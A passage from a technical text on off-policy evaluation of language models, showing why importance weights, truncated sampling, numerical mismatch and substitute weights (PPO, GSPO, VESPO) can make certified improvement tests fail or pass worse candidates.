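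Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, found that the variance of the ordinary reweighted estimate rose more than 300-fold when they increased the number of actions from 10 to 5,000 and kept the amount of data the same. A larger action set allows larger weights. If the baseline spreads its choices evenly over 5,000 actions and the candidate always picks the same one, that action has a weight of 5,000. But a fine-tuned model starts out as a copy of the baseline, and its weights grow exponentially with response length because small changes multiply, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

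The number of possible responses does cause other problems. Methods that rely on counting stop working, parts of the candidate's behaviour can be missing from the log altogether, and nobody can check the logged probabilities against observed frequencies.

### Responses almost never repeat

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, a method by Laroche and colleagues, counts how often each action occurs in each state instead of using importance weights. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. At the help desk, where each reply appears about 400 times in the test records, a threshold of 100 would let the method put all the probability on the reply with the highest estimated value, while a threshold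 of 1,000 would keep it from changing anything.

The theory behind the method sets the threshold at

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible value, ζ is the shortfall below the baseline that the user will tolerate, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. For a 5-by-5 grid with four moves, one of the paper's test problems, the logarithm is about 26 at δ = 0.05. With prefixes as states, S is so large that the logarithm is close to the number of prefixes itself. This is partly unfair to text, because most of the term covers uncertainty about which state comes next, and in text the next prefix is simply the old one plus the new token. But a guarantee for every prefix and token at once would still leave a logarithm of about 11,500.

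Laroche and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting to tune, but even a much lower one would hardly help. If the log holds one response to each of 10,000 different prompts, every prefix in it has a count of one and every other prefix has a count of zero. Any threshold above one then forces the new policy to copy the baseline at every position.

The most favourable log would contain 10,000 responses to a single prompt. Suppose the baseline chooses evenly between two tokens at every fifth position and always produces the same token at the others. After eight choices, about 39 responses still share each path, and after nine, about 20. With a threshold of 30 responses, the method could change the first 40 tokens of a 1,000-token response and would have to copy the baseline for the other 960. The result would also apply only to that prompt.

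Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, note that the smallest count is almost always zero even on very small tasks, and that the strictest settings force the algorithm to reproduce the baseline. For text, nearly every setting is that strict, so the method stays safe but certifies only the baseline.

One looser version lets the new policy lower the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it. It was even safer than the original in experiments by Laroche and colleagues, but it lacks the original's guarantee. Another, Soft-SPIBB, allows small changes to the probability of any action but limits their total, counting changes to uncertain actions more heavily. According to Simão and colleagues, its proven bound grows with the cube of the number of steps, although experiments suggest that the real dependence is closer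 to linear. For a response of 1,000 tokens, cubic growth means a factor of a billion.

Reweighting has the advantage of needing only one copy of a response, because the response's probability comes from the model rather than a count. But this only works if the baseline could have generated the response and the recorded probability is right.

### Tokens the baseline could not generate

Systems that truncate the model's distribution commonly use top-k or top-p sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. The system then rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one before sampling a token.

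Here is an example with three possible openings to an answer, where the baseline samples with top-p at 0.95:

| Opening | Baseline model | Baseline as sampled | Candidate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.9 |

The baseline succeeds 50% of the time and the candidate 62% of the time. The log contains no answers that begin with C, so the reweighted estimate for the candidate converges to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35. The candidate's gain of 0.12 therefore appears as a loss of 0.15, and more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the error always equals the candidate's expected reward on the missing actions, here 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

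As with capped weights, this reduces the test's power, but it makes the test unsafe only if rewards can be negative. Suppose a failure earns −1 and a success 0, and answers that begin with C always fail. The candidate's true reward is then −0.65, against −0.5 for the baseline, but its estimate is −0.35. The test accepts the worse model, and a larger log makes this more certain. Shifting the rewards so that the lowest is zero prevents this error here too.

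If truncation removes just 1% of the probability at each position, 99.996% of untruncated 1,000-token responses contain at least one token that the baseline could not have produced. This holds even if the candidate is the baseline's own model with truncation switched off. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) show in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that, for any kept token, the full model's probability divided by the truncated model's equals the total probability of the kept set. Here that ratio is 0.99 for each token, so the weight of each whole response is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. Because all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100% of the actual sample size, although the log covers only 0.004% of the candidate's responses.

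The average weight would reveal this only if the tester used probabilities computed after truncation. Wang and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by default returns log-probabilities computed before truncation. With those, every weight in the example is exactly 1, so the average doesn't reveal the problem.

For future logs, a tester can easily fix this by switching truncation off during generation. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of asynchronous training, does so by setting the temperature to 1, top-p to 1 and top-k to unlimited. For an existing log, a tester can restrict the candidate to tokens that the baseline could have sampled. Giving both models the same top-p setting doesn't achieve this, because fine-tuning can move a token into the candidate's set that was outside the baseline's. The baseline has to run alongside the candidate after release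 to supply the restriction. Sachdeva and colleagues warn that after several rounds of updates, a system might have to evaluate the whole sequence of earlier policies. The restricted candidate also can't use opening C, however good it is.

They consider two alternatives. The first fills in the missing rewards with predictions, so the result depends on those predictions being right. The second accepts only candidates that put little probability on missing actions, which they found particularly effective. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimate for a candidate with 2% of its probability on missing responses is at most 0.02 too low. A developer can measure that percentage without any rewards by sampling from the candidate and checking each token against the baseline's truncated set.

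### Probabilities that nobody can check

A help desk can verify its logged probabilities by counting how often it sends each reply, but almost no language model response occurs twice, so a developer has to trust the probability that the software reports. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model report different probabilities for the same response, because they add up the same quantities in different orders and computer arithmetic rounds at every step.

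The differences are largest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can switch one for the other. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated about 20 million tokens on 2,048 mathematics problems with one program and recomputed the probabilities with another. In the mixture-of-experts model, 94% of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer. The KL between the two programs was small for each token, but it adds up over a response. By the normal approximation, a test of an exact copy of the baseline would lose most of its data:

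| Model (Ma and colleagues) | KL per token (nats) | KL over 1,000 tokens | Effective sample size for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no experts | 0.00064 | 0.64 | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixture of experts | 0.0015 | 1.5 | 5% |
| The same, reusing the recorded choice of experts | 0.00075 | 0.75 | 22% |

The first figure is close to the 26% that Landesberg and Narayan measured for their clone. Ma and colleagues also generated much longer responses, averaging about 10,000 tokens. At that length, even the model without experts has a KL divergence of 6.4 nats from itself.

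Some errors are much larger than these averages. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found gaps of nearly 1 nat on extreme tokens, enough to change a weight by a factor of 2.7 at a single position. In one sentence from Qwen3-8B, the two programs disagreed about which token was most likely. Measurements by Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, imply that after reinforcement learning, the squared ratio between the two programs' probabilities averaged more than 22 per token in a mixture-of-experts model. It would be 1 if the programs agreed. At that value, even one-token responses would lose about 95% of the data, so the normal approximation in the table may underestimate the loss for such models.

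Number formats matter too. In experiments with arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues found an error of about 0.02 nats per token when the generating program used 8-bit numbers. On long responses the error came to 8.9 nats, or a factor of about 7,000 in the weight. With the 16-bit format BF16, it was below 0.001 nats per token. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the mismatch further with FP16, which also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision. The mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller than with BF16, where it grew with response length.

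Such errors can make a certificate false or only weak, depending on where they enter. Suppose the log holds the probabilities that the baseline actually sampled with, and the tester computes the candidate's probabilities in the training program. The weights still average 1, but the result applies to the candidate as the training program would run it, which differs slightly from the model users get.

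It is worse if the tester has to recompute the baseline's probabilities afterwards. Call the recomputed value b̂. The baseline's probability no longer cancels, and the weighted log averages to

Σ c(y | x) · [b(y | x) / b̂(y | x)] · r(x, y).

The ratio b/b̂ averages at least 1 over the baseline's responses, so the error tends to favour the candidate. Suppose the tester recomputes b̂ in the training program and scores an exact copy of Qwen3-8B in the generating program. At 1,000 tokens, the normal approximation gives an average weight of exp(2 × 0.64), or 3.6, so a true reward of 0.5 would be estimated as 1.8. An error that large is easy to notice, but a KL of only 0.00005 nats per token still inflates the estimate by about 10%, adding 0.05 to a reward of 0.5. For a candidate at K = 2, the average weight of 10,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.07, so it wouldn't reliably reveal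 a 10% inflation. Scoring both models in the training program removes the error for an exact copy, but removes it for a real candidate only to the extent that the two models' errors match.

The weights can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. If a log stores only text, converting it back into tokens can produce a different sequence from the one the model generated, so Li and colleagues recommend storing the token numbers instead. The logged model may also be an older copy than the tester thinks. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) list such staleness among the main causes of mismatch, and they leave responses with too large a mismatch out of training.

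Unlike missing support, these errors are largely avoidable. *Sampler Replay* (2026) reports that computing the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers makes the token ratio between programs nearly always 1. The zero-mismatch study describes a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's to the last bit, though it runs somewhat slower. A developer who plans a certified test should probably accept the slower speed when collecting the log, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the original probabilities later.

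### Grouping similar responses

If there are too many responses, an obvious idea is to treat similar ones as the same. Saito and Joachims give each action an embedding, meaning a description such as a film's genre or a list of numbers, and replace the usual weight with

w(x, e) = p(e | x, candidate) / p(e | x, baseline),

where e is the embedding. The question becomes how much more often the candidate produces this kind of action. In their toy example with three actions, one action has a weight of 4 and another is missing from the log. After conversion to three embeddings, the largest weight is 1.5 and nothing is missing, because each embedding can arise from any of the actions.

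The method is unbiased if the baseline produces every embedding that the candidate does and the action affects the reward only through the embedding. Saito and Joachims call the second condition "no direct effect". For text, it means that two responses to the same prompt with the same embedding must have the same expected reward, even if their wording differs.

Suppose the embedding records only whether an answer is long or short. The baseline writes long and short answers equally often, and 60% of its long answers and 40% of its short ones are right. The candidate writes long answers 90% of the time. The weights are then 1.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, the effective sample size is about 6,100 out of 10,000, and the candidate's estimated success rate is 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the baseline. But if the candidate has learned to pad its answers and only 45% of its long ones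 are right, its true success rate is 0.445, and the test accepts a worse model with almost complete confidence.

A more detailed embedding reduces this risk but moves the weights back toward their original values, which they reach when each response has its own embedding. Saito and Joachims suggest deliberately dropping some detail to reduce the total error, which is sensible for a best estimate. But a certificate needs a lower bound, and the bias from dropped detail can go in either direction and doesn't shrink as the log grows.

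For some tasks the condition holds by design. If a program grades only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the final answer can serve as the embedding. But the weight is then hard to compute because it requires the total probability of all the responses that lead to that answer. In practice a tester would have to estimate this probability by sampling from the candidate, and it would be simpler to grade the samples.

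Outside such cases, the condition is hard to defend. Saito and Joachims themselves say it is difficult to verify in practice. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call it unrealistic and offer an estimator that has weaker assumptions and also uses a reward estimate. A log can show that the condition fails, for example if answers with the same embedding get different grades depending on their style, but not that it holds, because the candidate may write a kind of answer that shares an embedding with logged answers but never appears among them. For example, one wrong digit can ruin a calculation while barely changing a numerical embedding of the text.

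Grouping by state runs into the same difficulty. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) weights each state by how much more often the new policy reaches it than the old one does. The variance then need not grow exponentially with the number of steps, because many different histories can lead to the same state. In text, only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, so the weight of the prefix is again the full product of its token ratios. To reduce the variance, the tester would have to treat different prefixes as the same state and know that their differences don't affect the reward.

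## Whether reweighting by token, prefix or whole response helps

Reinforcement learning systems often train on responses from an older copy of the model, and they mostly replace the whole-response weight with a substitute that stays close to 1. A certified improvement test can't rely on these substitutes when the reward comes at the end of the response, because they all estimate something other than the candidate's average reward, and some make a worse candidate look better.

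### What each weight estimates

Let ρ_t be the token ratio at position t, the candidate's probability c divided by the baseline's b. The weights in use are:

- the token ratio, ρ_t
- the prefix weight, ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_t
- the whole-response weight, w = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T
- the length-normalised weight, w^(1/T), which is the geometric mean of the token ratios
- a clipped or reshaped whole-response weight, φ(w), such as min(w, C) for some cap C.

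Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the token ratio ρ_t. So does group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. The average of ρ_t · r over the log, where r is the final reward, gives the average reward when the candidate generates the token at position t and the baseline generates all the others. Summing the average of (ρ_t − 1) · r over all positions gives the total gain from these one-token switches. Han and Hu show that token-level methods follow the gradient of this total, which is only a surrogate for the true gain. The two agree closely while the models are nearly identical. As the models diverge, the token ratio omits more of the exact correction, and *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that training then becomes unstable or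 even collapses.

The prefix weight estimates what would happen if the candidate wrote the first t tokens and the baseline wrote the rest. The estimate is unbiased for any quantity that depends only on the first t tokens. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, call this weight the cumulative token ratio and use it to weight the training signal at each token. They prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased and that the prefix weight has lower variance than the whole-response weight. The proof assumes the signal for each token depends only on the text up to that token. Their implementation instead uses the reward for the whole response, the rest of which was written by the older model, so the proof doesn't fully cover their method.

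*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the length-normalised weight under the name GSPO. Shen and colleagues show that it corresponds to a policy whose probabilities are proportional to b^(1−1/T) · c^(1/T), where b and c are the baseline's and candidate's probabilities for a response of T tokens. At 1,000 tokens this policy is almost exactly the baseline, so the weights are stable but measure very little about the candidate. Under the normal approximation, the policy's KL from the baseline is K/T², where K is the candidate's whole-response KL. For K = 10 and T = 1,000, this is 0.00001 nats, and two policies this close can't differ in success rate by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

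The reshaped weight that Shen and colleagues propose in VESPO is

φ(w) = w^c₁ · exp(c₂ · (1 − w)),

with c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3 for responses that score above average for their prompt, and c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 2 for the others. It equals 1 at w = 1, never exceeds about 1.24 and falls steeply for large weights. At w = 10, the first setting gives about 2 × 10^−10. When K is 10, a typical response from the candidate has a weight of about 22,000, so VESPO ignores nearly everything that the candidate would write. This stops stale data from derailing the training, but an estimate of the candidate's reward needs exactly those responses.

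### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 only if both are good. The baseline picks a good token with probability 0.5 each time and the candidate with probability 0.9, so their true success rates are 0.25 and 0.81. The ratio of the candidate's probability to the baseline's is 1.8 for a good token. Only responses with two good tokens contribute to the estimate, and they make up a quarter of the log. Their whole-response weight is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, which gives an estimate of 0.25 × 3.24 = 0.81, the candidate's true success rate. The last-token ratio and the geometric mean of the two ratios are both 1.8, so weighting by either gives 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45.

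The table adds the mean squared weight from the earlier example, in which each token ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 and a response has 1,000 tokens:

| Weight | Estimate in the two-token example (true value 0.81) | Unbiased for a reward at the end? | Mean squared weight at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token ratio (PPO, GRPO) | 0.45 | No | 1.01 |
| Prefix weight, first half only | 0.45 | No | 145 |
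| Whole-response weight | 0.81 | Yes | 21,000 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 0.45 | No | 0.99 |
| Whole-response weight capped at 2 | 0.50 | No, too low | At most 2 |
| VESPO, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3 | 0.003 | No | At most 1.5 |

The surrogate does somewhat better than any single token ratio. Switching either token alone raises the success rate from 0.25 to 0.45, so the surrogate adds 0.20 for each position and predicts 0.65. The actual rate is 0.81, because changing both tokens together adds another 0.16.

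In this example the substitutes only understate an improvement, which would reduce a test's power somewhat. The surrogate can also overstate one. Suppose raters want exactly one warning in an answer that has two natural places for one. The baseline puts a warning in each place independently with probability 0.4 and gets it right 48% of the time. The candidate uses probability 0.9 for each place, so it usually gives two warnings and gets it right only 18% of the time. If the candidate controls only one of the two places, the success rate rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, a gain of 0.10 over the baseline. The surrogate adds this gain once for each place and predicts a success rate of 0.68, when the true rate is 0.18. With enough data, a test based on the surrogate would accept this candidate almost every time.

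### A false pass from length normalisation

Suppose responses are 100 tokens long and the baseline succeeds half the time. Every successful response has a whole-response weight of 0.9. Half of the failures have a weight of exp(−10), because the candidate almost never produces them, and the other half have a weight of about 2.2, so the average weight is 1. The candidate's true success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, below the baseline's 0.5.

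Taking the hundredth root changes the picture:

| Responses | Share of the log | Whole-response weight | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50% | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Failures the candidate avoids | 25% | 0.00005 | 0.905 |
| Failures the candidate favours | 25% | 2.2 | 1.008 |

The geometric means average 0.978. Self-normalisation divides by this average, so the estimated success rate is 0.5 × 0.999 / 0.978, or about 51%. Taking the root has shrunk the large weights much more than the tiny ones in absolute terms. The estimate therefore rises for the failures the candidate avoids but hardly falls for the ones it favours.

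With 1,000 logged responses, the standard error of the estimated gain is about 0.0006, so the test accepts the worse model with near certainty. The effective sample size is 99.8% of the log, so the usual warning sign is absent too. Whole-response weights would have worked well here, with an effective sample size of 62% and an estimate of 45% for the candidate.

Leaving out self-normalisation avoids the error in this case, giving an estimate of 49.95%, just below the baseline's 50%. More generally, if all responses have the same length and rewards are non-negative, whenever the geometric means show a gain in the long run, the whole-response weights do too. But real responses vary in length. Suppose half of the baseline's correct answers are 10 tokens long with a weight of 1.5, and half are 1,000 tokens long with a weight of 0.4. The candidate's true success rate is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The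 geometric means are 1.041 and 0.999, so the estimate is 0.51, again a false pass. Shen and colleagues call the underlying problem conflation, in which two responses with the same average log-ratio per token get the same normalised weight, even if one is a hundred times as long and its true weight is far more extreme.

Han and Hu point out another problem with clipped or reshaped weights. Adding a constant to all rewards changes the policy gradient unless the weights are exact, so with altered weights the result depends on whether a failure earns 0 or −1. They remove this dependence by using the covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient term. A test would similarly use the covariance between the reward and the weight, which equals the true gain when the weights are exact. In the 100-token example, the covariance between the reward and the geometric mean is +0.011, so this test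 would also pass the worse candidate.

### Which biased weights are safe

A biased test can still be safe. When rewards are non-negative, a lower bound stays valid for any φ(w) that is never larger than w, such as one that caps the weights or one that discards every response whose weight is above C. The geometric mean violates this condition whenever w is below 1, which is why the responses above with a weight of 0.00005 counted as 0.905.

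Clipping from both sides fails for the same reason. Suppose the baseline succeeds half the time, and four-fifths of its successes have a weight of 1.2 while the rest have a weight near zero. The candidate's true success rate is about 0.48, which is below the baseline's 0.5. Clipping the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 raises the near-zero weights to 0.8, so the estimate becomes 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.56, which is above the baseline's rate.

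VESPO is safe in this narrow sense, at least after rescaling. Shen and colleagues calculate the largest value of φ(w)/w as part of their variance bound. It is 1 when c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 2, so that weight never exceeds w. For the other setting it is 2.46, so a tester would have to divide the weight by 2.46. But the resulting bound is weak. In the two-token example, the first setting gives 0.096, well below the baseline's 0.25. A plain cap at 1.24, the largest value this φ takes, gives 0.31. For a test, the cap always does at least as well, because a weight that exceeds neither w nor 1.24 can't exceed min(w, 1.24). Smooth reshaping may still help an optimiser.

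*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more unusual substitute. The method accepts each logged token with probability ρ_t / M, where M is the largest token ratio at that position. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1 and rejected ones keep their ratio. The paper proves that accepted tokens follow the candidate's distribution, but this doesn't imply that the mixture of accepted and rejected tokens is unbiased. For example, suppose a single token is good with probability 0.5 under the baseline and 0.9 under the candidate. M is then 1.8, so the method accepts every good token and gives it a weight of 1. The estimated share of good tokens stays at 0.5, or 0.78 after self-normalisation, instead of 0.9.

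Clipping also changes which response lengths count. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured whole-response weights for 217,454 responses from a training run. The log weights were roughly normal, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 times the square root of the response length, or about 1 at 1,000 tokens and 3 at 10,000. If all of this spread reflects a real difference between the models, K is about 0.46 nats at 1,000 tokens, even though the weights only compared a model with the copy that had generated its current batch.

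With this spread, a fixed clipping range that reaches up to 1.67 would exclude about 60% of 1,000-token responses and 87% of 10,000-token ones. A typical GSPO range of 0.0004 around 1 would instead exclude more of the shorter responses (about 68%) than the longer ones (19%). Mao and colleagues widen the range with the square root of the length, which makes the excluded share roughly constant. Zhang and colleagues do much the same with prefix weights. Both methods give an optimiser a fairer mix of lengths, but the weighted average still isn't the candidate's reward.

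### Why state-visitation ratios don't help

In other areas of reinforcement learning, researchers avoid the product by weighting each state by its visitation ratio, which is how often the candidate reaches it divided by how often the baseline does. Suppose the choices in the 10% example controlled a thermostat, and the room always returned to the same temperature before the next choice. Both policies would visit that state equally often, so its visitation ratio would be 1 and only the current choice would need reweighting. The mean squared weight would then stay at 1.01 for all 1,000 steps instead of growing to 21,000.

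*Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) explains why this reduction in variance disappears for text. In any process, a state's visitation ratio is the average of the products of action ratios over all the histories that lead to it, and this averaging lowers the variance. A prefix has only one history, so there is nothing to average, and the visitation ratio equals the prefix weight for every response.

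Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, show that no cleverer estimator gets around this in general. They derive efficiency bounds. An efficiency bound, divided by the number of logged sequences, is the smallest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can reach in a very large log. A process is Markov if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For a process of T steps, with R the largest reward per step, their results are:

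- Markov: the efficiency bound is at most C′ · R² · T², where C′ is the largest visitation ratio.
- Not Markov: it is at most C^T · R² · T², where C is the largest ratio for a single action, and in general it really does grow exponentially with T.

Formally, text generation is Markov if the state is the whole prefix. But C′ is then the largest possible product of token ratios, about 2 × 10^41 in the 10% example, so the polynomial bound is useless. Kallus and Uehara likewise note that the two efficiency bounds coincide for any process that becomes Markov only when its history is included in the state. They repeat this in *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies policies defined as small deviations from the logged one.

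For a language model with one reward at the end, their formula simplifies. Apart from a term for differences between prompts, the efficiency bound is the baseline's average of

w² · Var(r | x, y),

where Var(r | x, y) is how much the reward of a fixed response varies, for example because raters disagree. If that variance is V² for every response, the bound is at least exp(K) · V². (This agrees with their general lower bound once a logarithm that seems to be missing from the printed condition is put back.) Take K = 10 and raters who approve each response with a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, so that V² is 0.16. A standard error of 0.01 then requires at least 35 million logged responses, whatever the estimator. Knowing the baseline's probabilities exactly doesn't lower the bound.

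The exponential term vanishes if a program grades the responses and always gives the same response the same grade, because V² is then zero. The bound describes an infinitely large log, which would contain every possible response and its grade, so an estimator could look the grades up. No real log comes close to containing all 10^5,000 possible responses, and the exp(K) threshold for finite logs still applies.

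A second approach relies on repeated visits to similar states. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), Kallus and Uehara study processes that never end. If such a process is Markov, follows the same rules at every step and keeps mixing through its states, one long record can be enough for an accurate estimate. A response has no such repetition, because it never returns to an earlier prefix. Without that structure, they find that evaluation is feasible only if the policies are close enough for the discounting of later rewards to outpace the growth of the weights. Language model training usually doesn't discount rewards at all, and with token ratios of up to 1.1, each step would have to count for less than 91% of the one before, so rewards more than a few dozen tokens away would hardly matter.

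### Early rewards and agents with several turns

Prefix weights help if the reward is determined before the response ends. Suppose a response states its answer within the first 100 tokens and spends the other 900 explaining it, and a program grades only the answer. The ratios for the last 900 tokens average 1 whatever the answer was, so they only add noise. In the 10% example, dropping them reduces the mean squared weight from 21,000 to 2.7. This raises the effective sample size of a log of 10,000 responses from less than 1 to about 3,700, and the estimate is still unbiased.

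If several rewards arrive along the way, each reward r_t needs only the weight of its own prefix. The estimate is the average of

Σ (ρ_1 · … · ρ_t) · r_t, summed over t,

and Kallus and Uehara describe the alternative, multiplying the total reward by the whole-response weight, as having a higher variance. The saving is limited by the last reward that counts, though. If a 1,000-token response has ten graded parts of equal length, the tenth part still carries the full weight of about 1,000 tokens, and its noise dominates the sum. A developer could certify only the early parts, but a model can improve on those while getting worse at the rest. Reasoning models gain little either way, because they usually give the answer after the reasoning.

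An agent's transcript mixes the model's tokens with text from its environment, such as search results or program output. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained models that wrote and ran Python code over up to five turns and 8,000 tokens. The probability of such a transcript is the product of the model's probabilities and the environment's. Siboni notes that the environment's part cancels in the ratio, even if the environment is random, as long as the transcript records what happened. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how likely a search result was.

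Excluding program output from the weight can make a large difference. If 5,000 of 8,000 tokens are program output, only the other 3,000 contribute to the weight. At 0.002 nats per token, K is 6 instead of 16, and exp(K) falls from about 9 million to about 400. But the model's own token ratios still multiply across all the turns, so exp(K) becomes large again in longer tasks with more commands.

The cancellation also requires the environment to be the same for both models. If a website has changed since the log was made, or the language model simulating the user has been updated, the environment's probabilities differ and nobody knows their ratio. A simpler mistake is to include tool output when computing the model's probabilities. The baseline didn't write those tokens, so their ratios don't belong in the product and don't have to average 1.

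Visitation ratios might regain their advantage if an agent discarded its transcript after each stage and continued from a short summary and the current state of its files. Many different histories could then lead to the same starting point for the next stage. The summary and files would have to contain everything that affects later behaviour and the reward, and the same starting points would have to recur often enough to estimate how frequently each model reaches them. They probably wouldn't recur often enough for a coding agent that writes free-form summaries, but they might for one that chooses from a small set of checkpoints.

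### Why good training results don't validate the weights

The substitutes often work well in training. When each batch was split into 64 successive updates, Shen and colleagues' VESPO reached an average accuracy of 61.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.6% for GRPO and 47.6% for GSPO. The evidence on length normalisation is mixed. Adding it to VESPO made training collapse at around step 350, but Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO, which uses it, stabilises the training of mixture-of-experts models.

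None of this shows that the weights estimate reward accurately. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a GSPO-style method, once with length-normalised weights and once without weights, with clipping both times. The learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO's benefit therefore seems to come from clipping, which leaves out extreme responses, and the reweighting may be unnecessary.

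Siboni's experiments separate the two goals most clearly. On a toy task with six tokens and a vocabulary of four, small enough for exact calculation, the full prefix correction had no bias. But at the largest policy difference tested, its mean squared error was about ten times that of PPO's token ratio, and its effective sample size was about a quarter of the actual one. Raising the prefix weight to the power 0.25 gave the lowest error, about a third below PPO's, and an update direction closer to the true gradient. For training, these gains are worth the bias that partial correction introduces. In scheduling tasks, partial correction sped up learning when used briefly at the start, but keeping the correction on throughout had no benefit or did harm.

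An optimiser can tolerate bias because it soon gets new data. If a step is slightly wrong, the next batch of responses comes from the changed model, so the error shows up in the new data. A certified test makes one decision from one log, and a bias of a single percentage point can reverse it, as in the 100-token example. Shen, Zhang, Mao and their colleagues all judge their trained models by running them on benchmark problems, not by reweighting old responses. A developer can use any of these weights to produce a candidate, but when the reward comes at the end of the response, the test needs the whole-response weight or a version of it that can only err downwards.

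## Improvement guarantees that bound the size of the update

The other classical way to guarantee improvement keeps the biased token ratios and subtracts the largest error their bias could cause. Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced the idea in 2002, and John Schulman and colleagues turned it into a training algorithm, trust region policy optimization, in 2015. The method avoids long products of ratios, but for responses of thousands of tokens, the amount to subtract is larger than any possible improvement unless the two models are nearly identical. When they are, ordinary importance weights work better.

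### The surrogate and its error

The surrogate is again the total gain from one-token switches, the baseline's average of r · Σ (ρ_t − 1).

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give its exact error for a response with one reward at the end:

surrogate − true gain = the baseline's average of r · Σ (ρ_t − 1) · (1 − ρ_{t+1} · … · ρ_T).

The last factor is zero if the two models agree on everything after position t, so the error comes from changes that interact. In the example with two optional warnings, the surrogate gain was +0.20 and the true gain was −0.30, an error of 0.50.

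If the surrogate's error is at most B, a surrogate value above B guarantees improvement. A certificate must also allow for sampling noise, since the surrogate is an average over a limited log. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a term for this noise to the bound by Qi and colleagues. More data shrinks that term but leaves B unchanged.

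### Why the bound grows with the square of the length

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Let v be the largest such distance between the two models' next-token probabilities after any prefix. With rewards between 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. The surrogate measures each one-token switch on prefixes that the baseline wrote. The true gain is the sum of the same switches measured on prefixes that the candidate wrote.
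2. One switch changes the expected reward by at most 2v.
3. A prefix at position t contains t − 1 tokens, and each adds at most v to the distance between the two models' prefixes. That distance is therefore at most (t − 1) · v.
4. The error at position t is at most twice the product of these two limits, or 4(t − 1) · v². Over T positions this adds up to 2T(T − 1) · v².

One factor of T comes from the number of positions and the other from the drift of the prefixes. Schulman's original bound has 1/(1 − γ)² in place of T², where γ is the discount on later rewards. That bound becomes infinite without discounting (γ = 1), so Qi and colleagues derived a version for responses of limited length.

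Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2). If d is the largest per-token KL after any prefix, the error bound becomes T(T − 1) · d. For T = 4,096 tokens and d = 0.0001, the error bound is about 1,677, while the reward can't exceed 1.

### Tighter bounds for long responses

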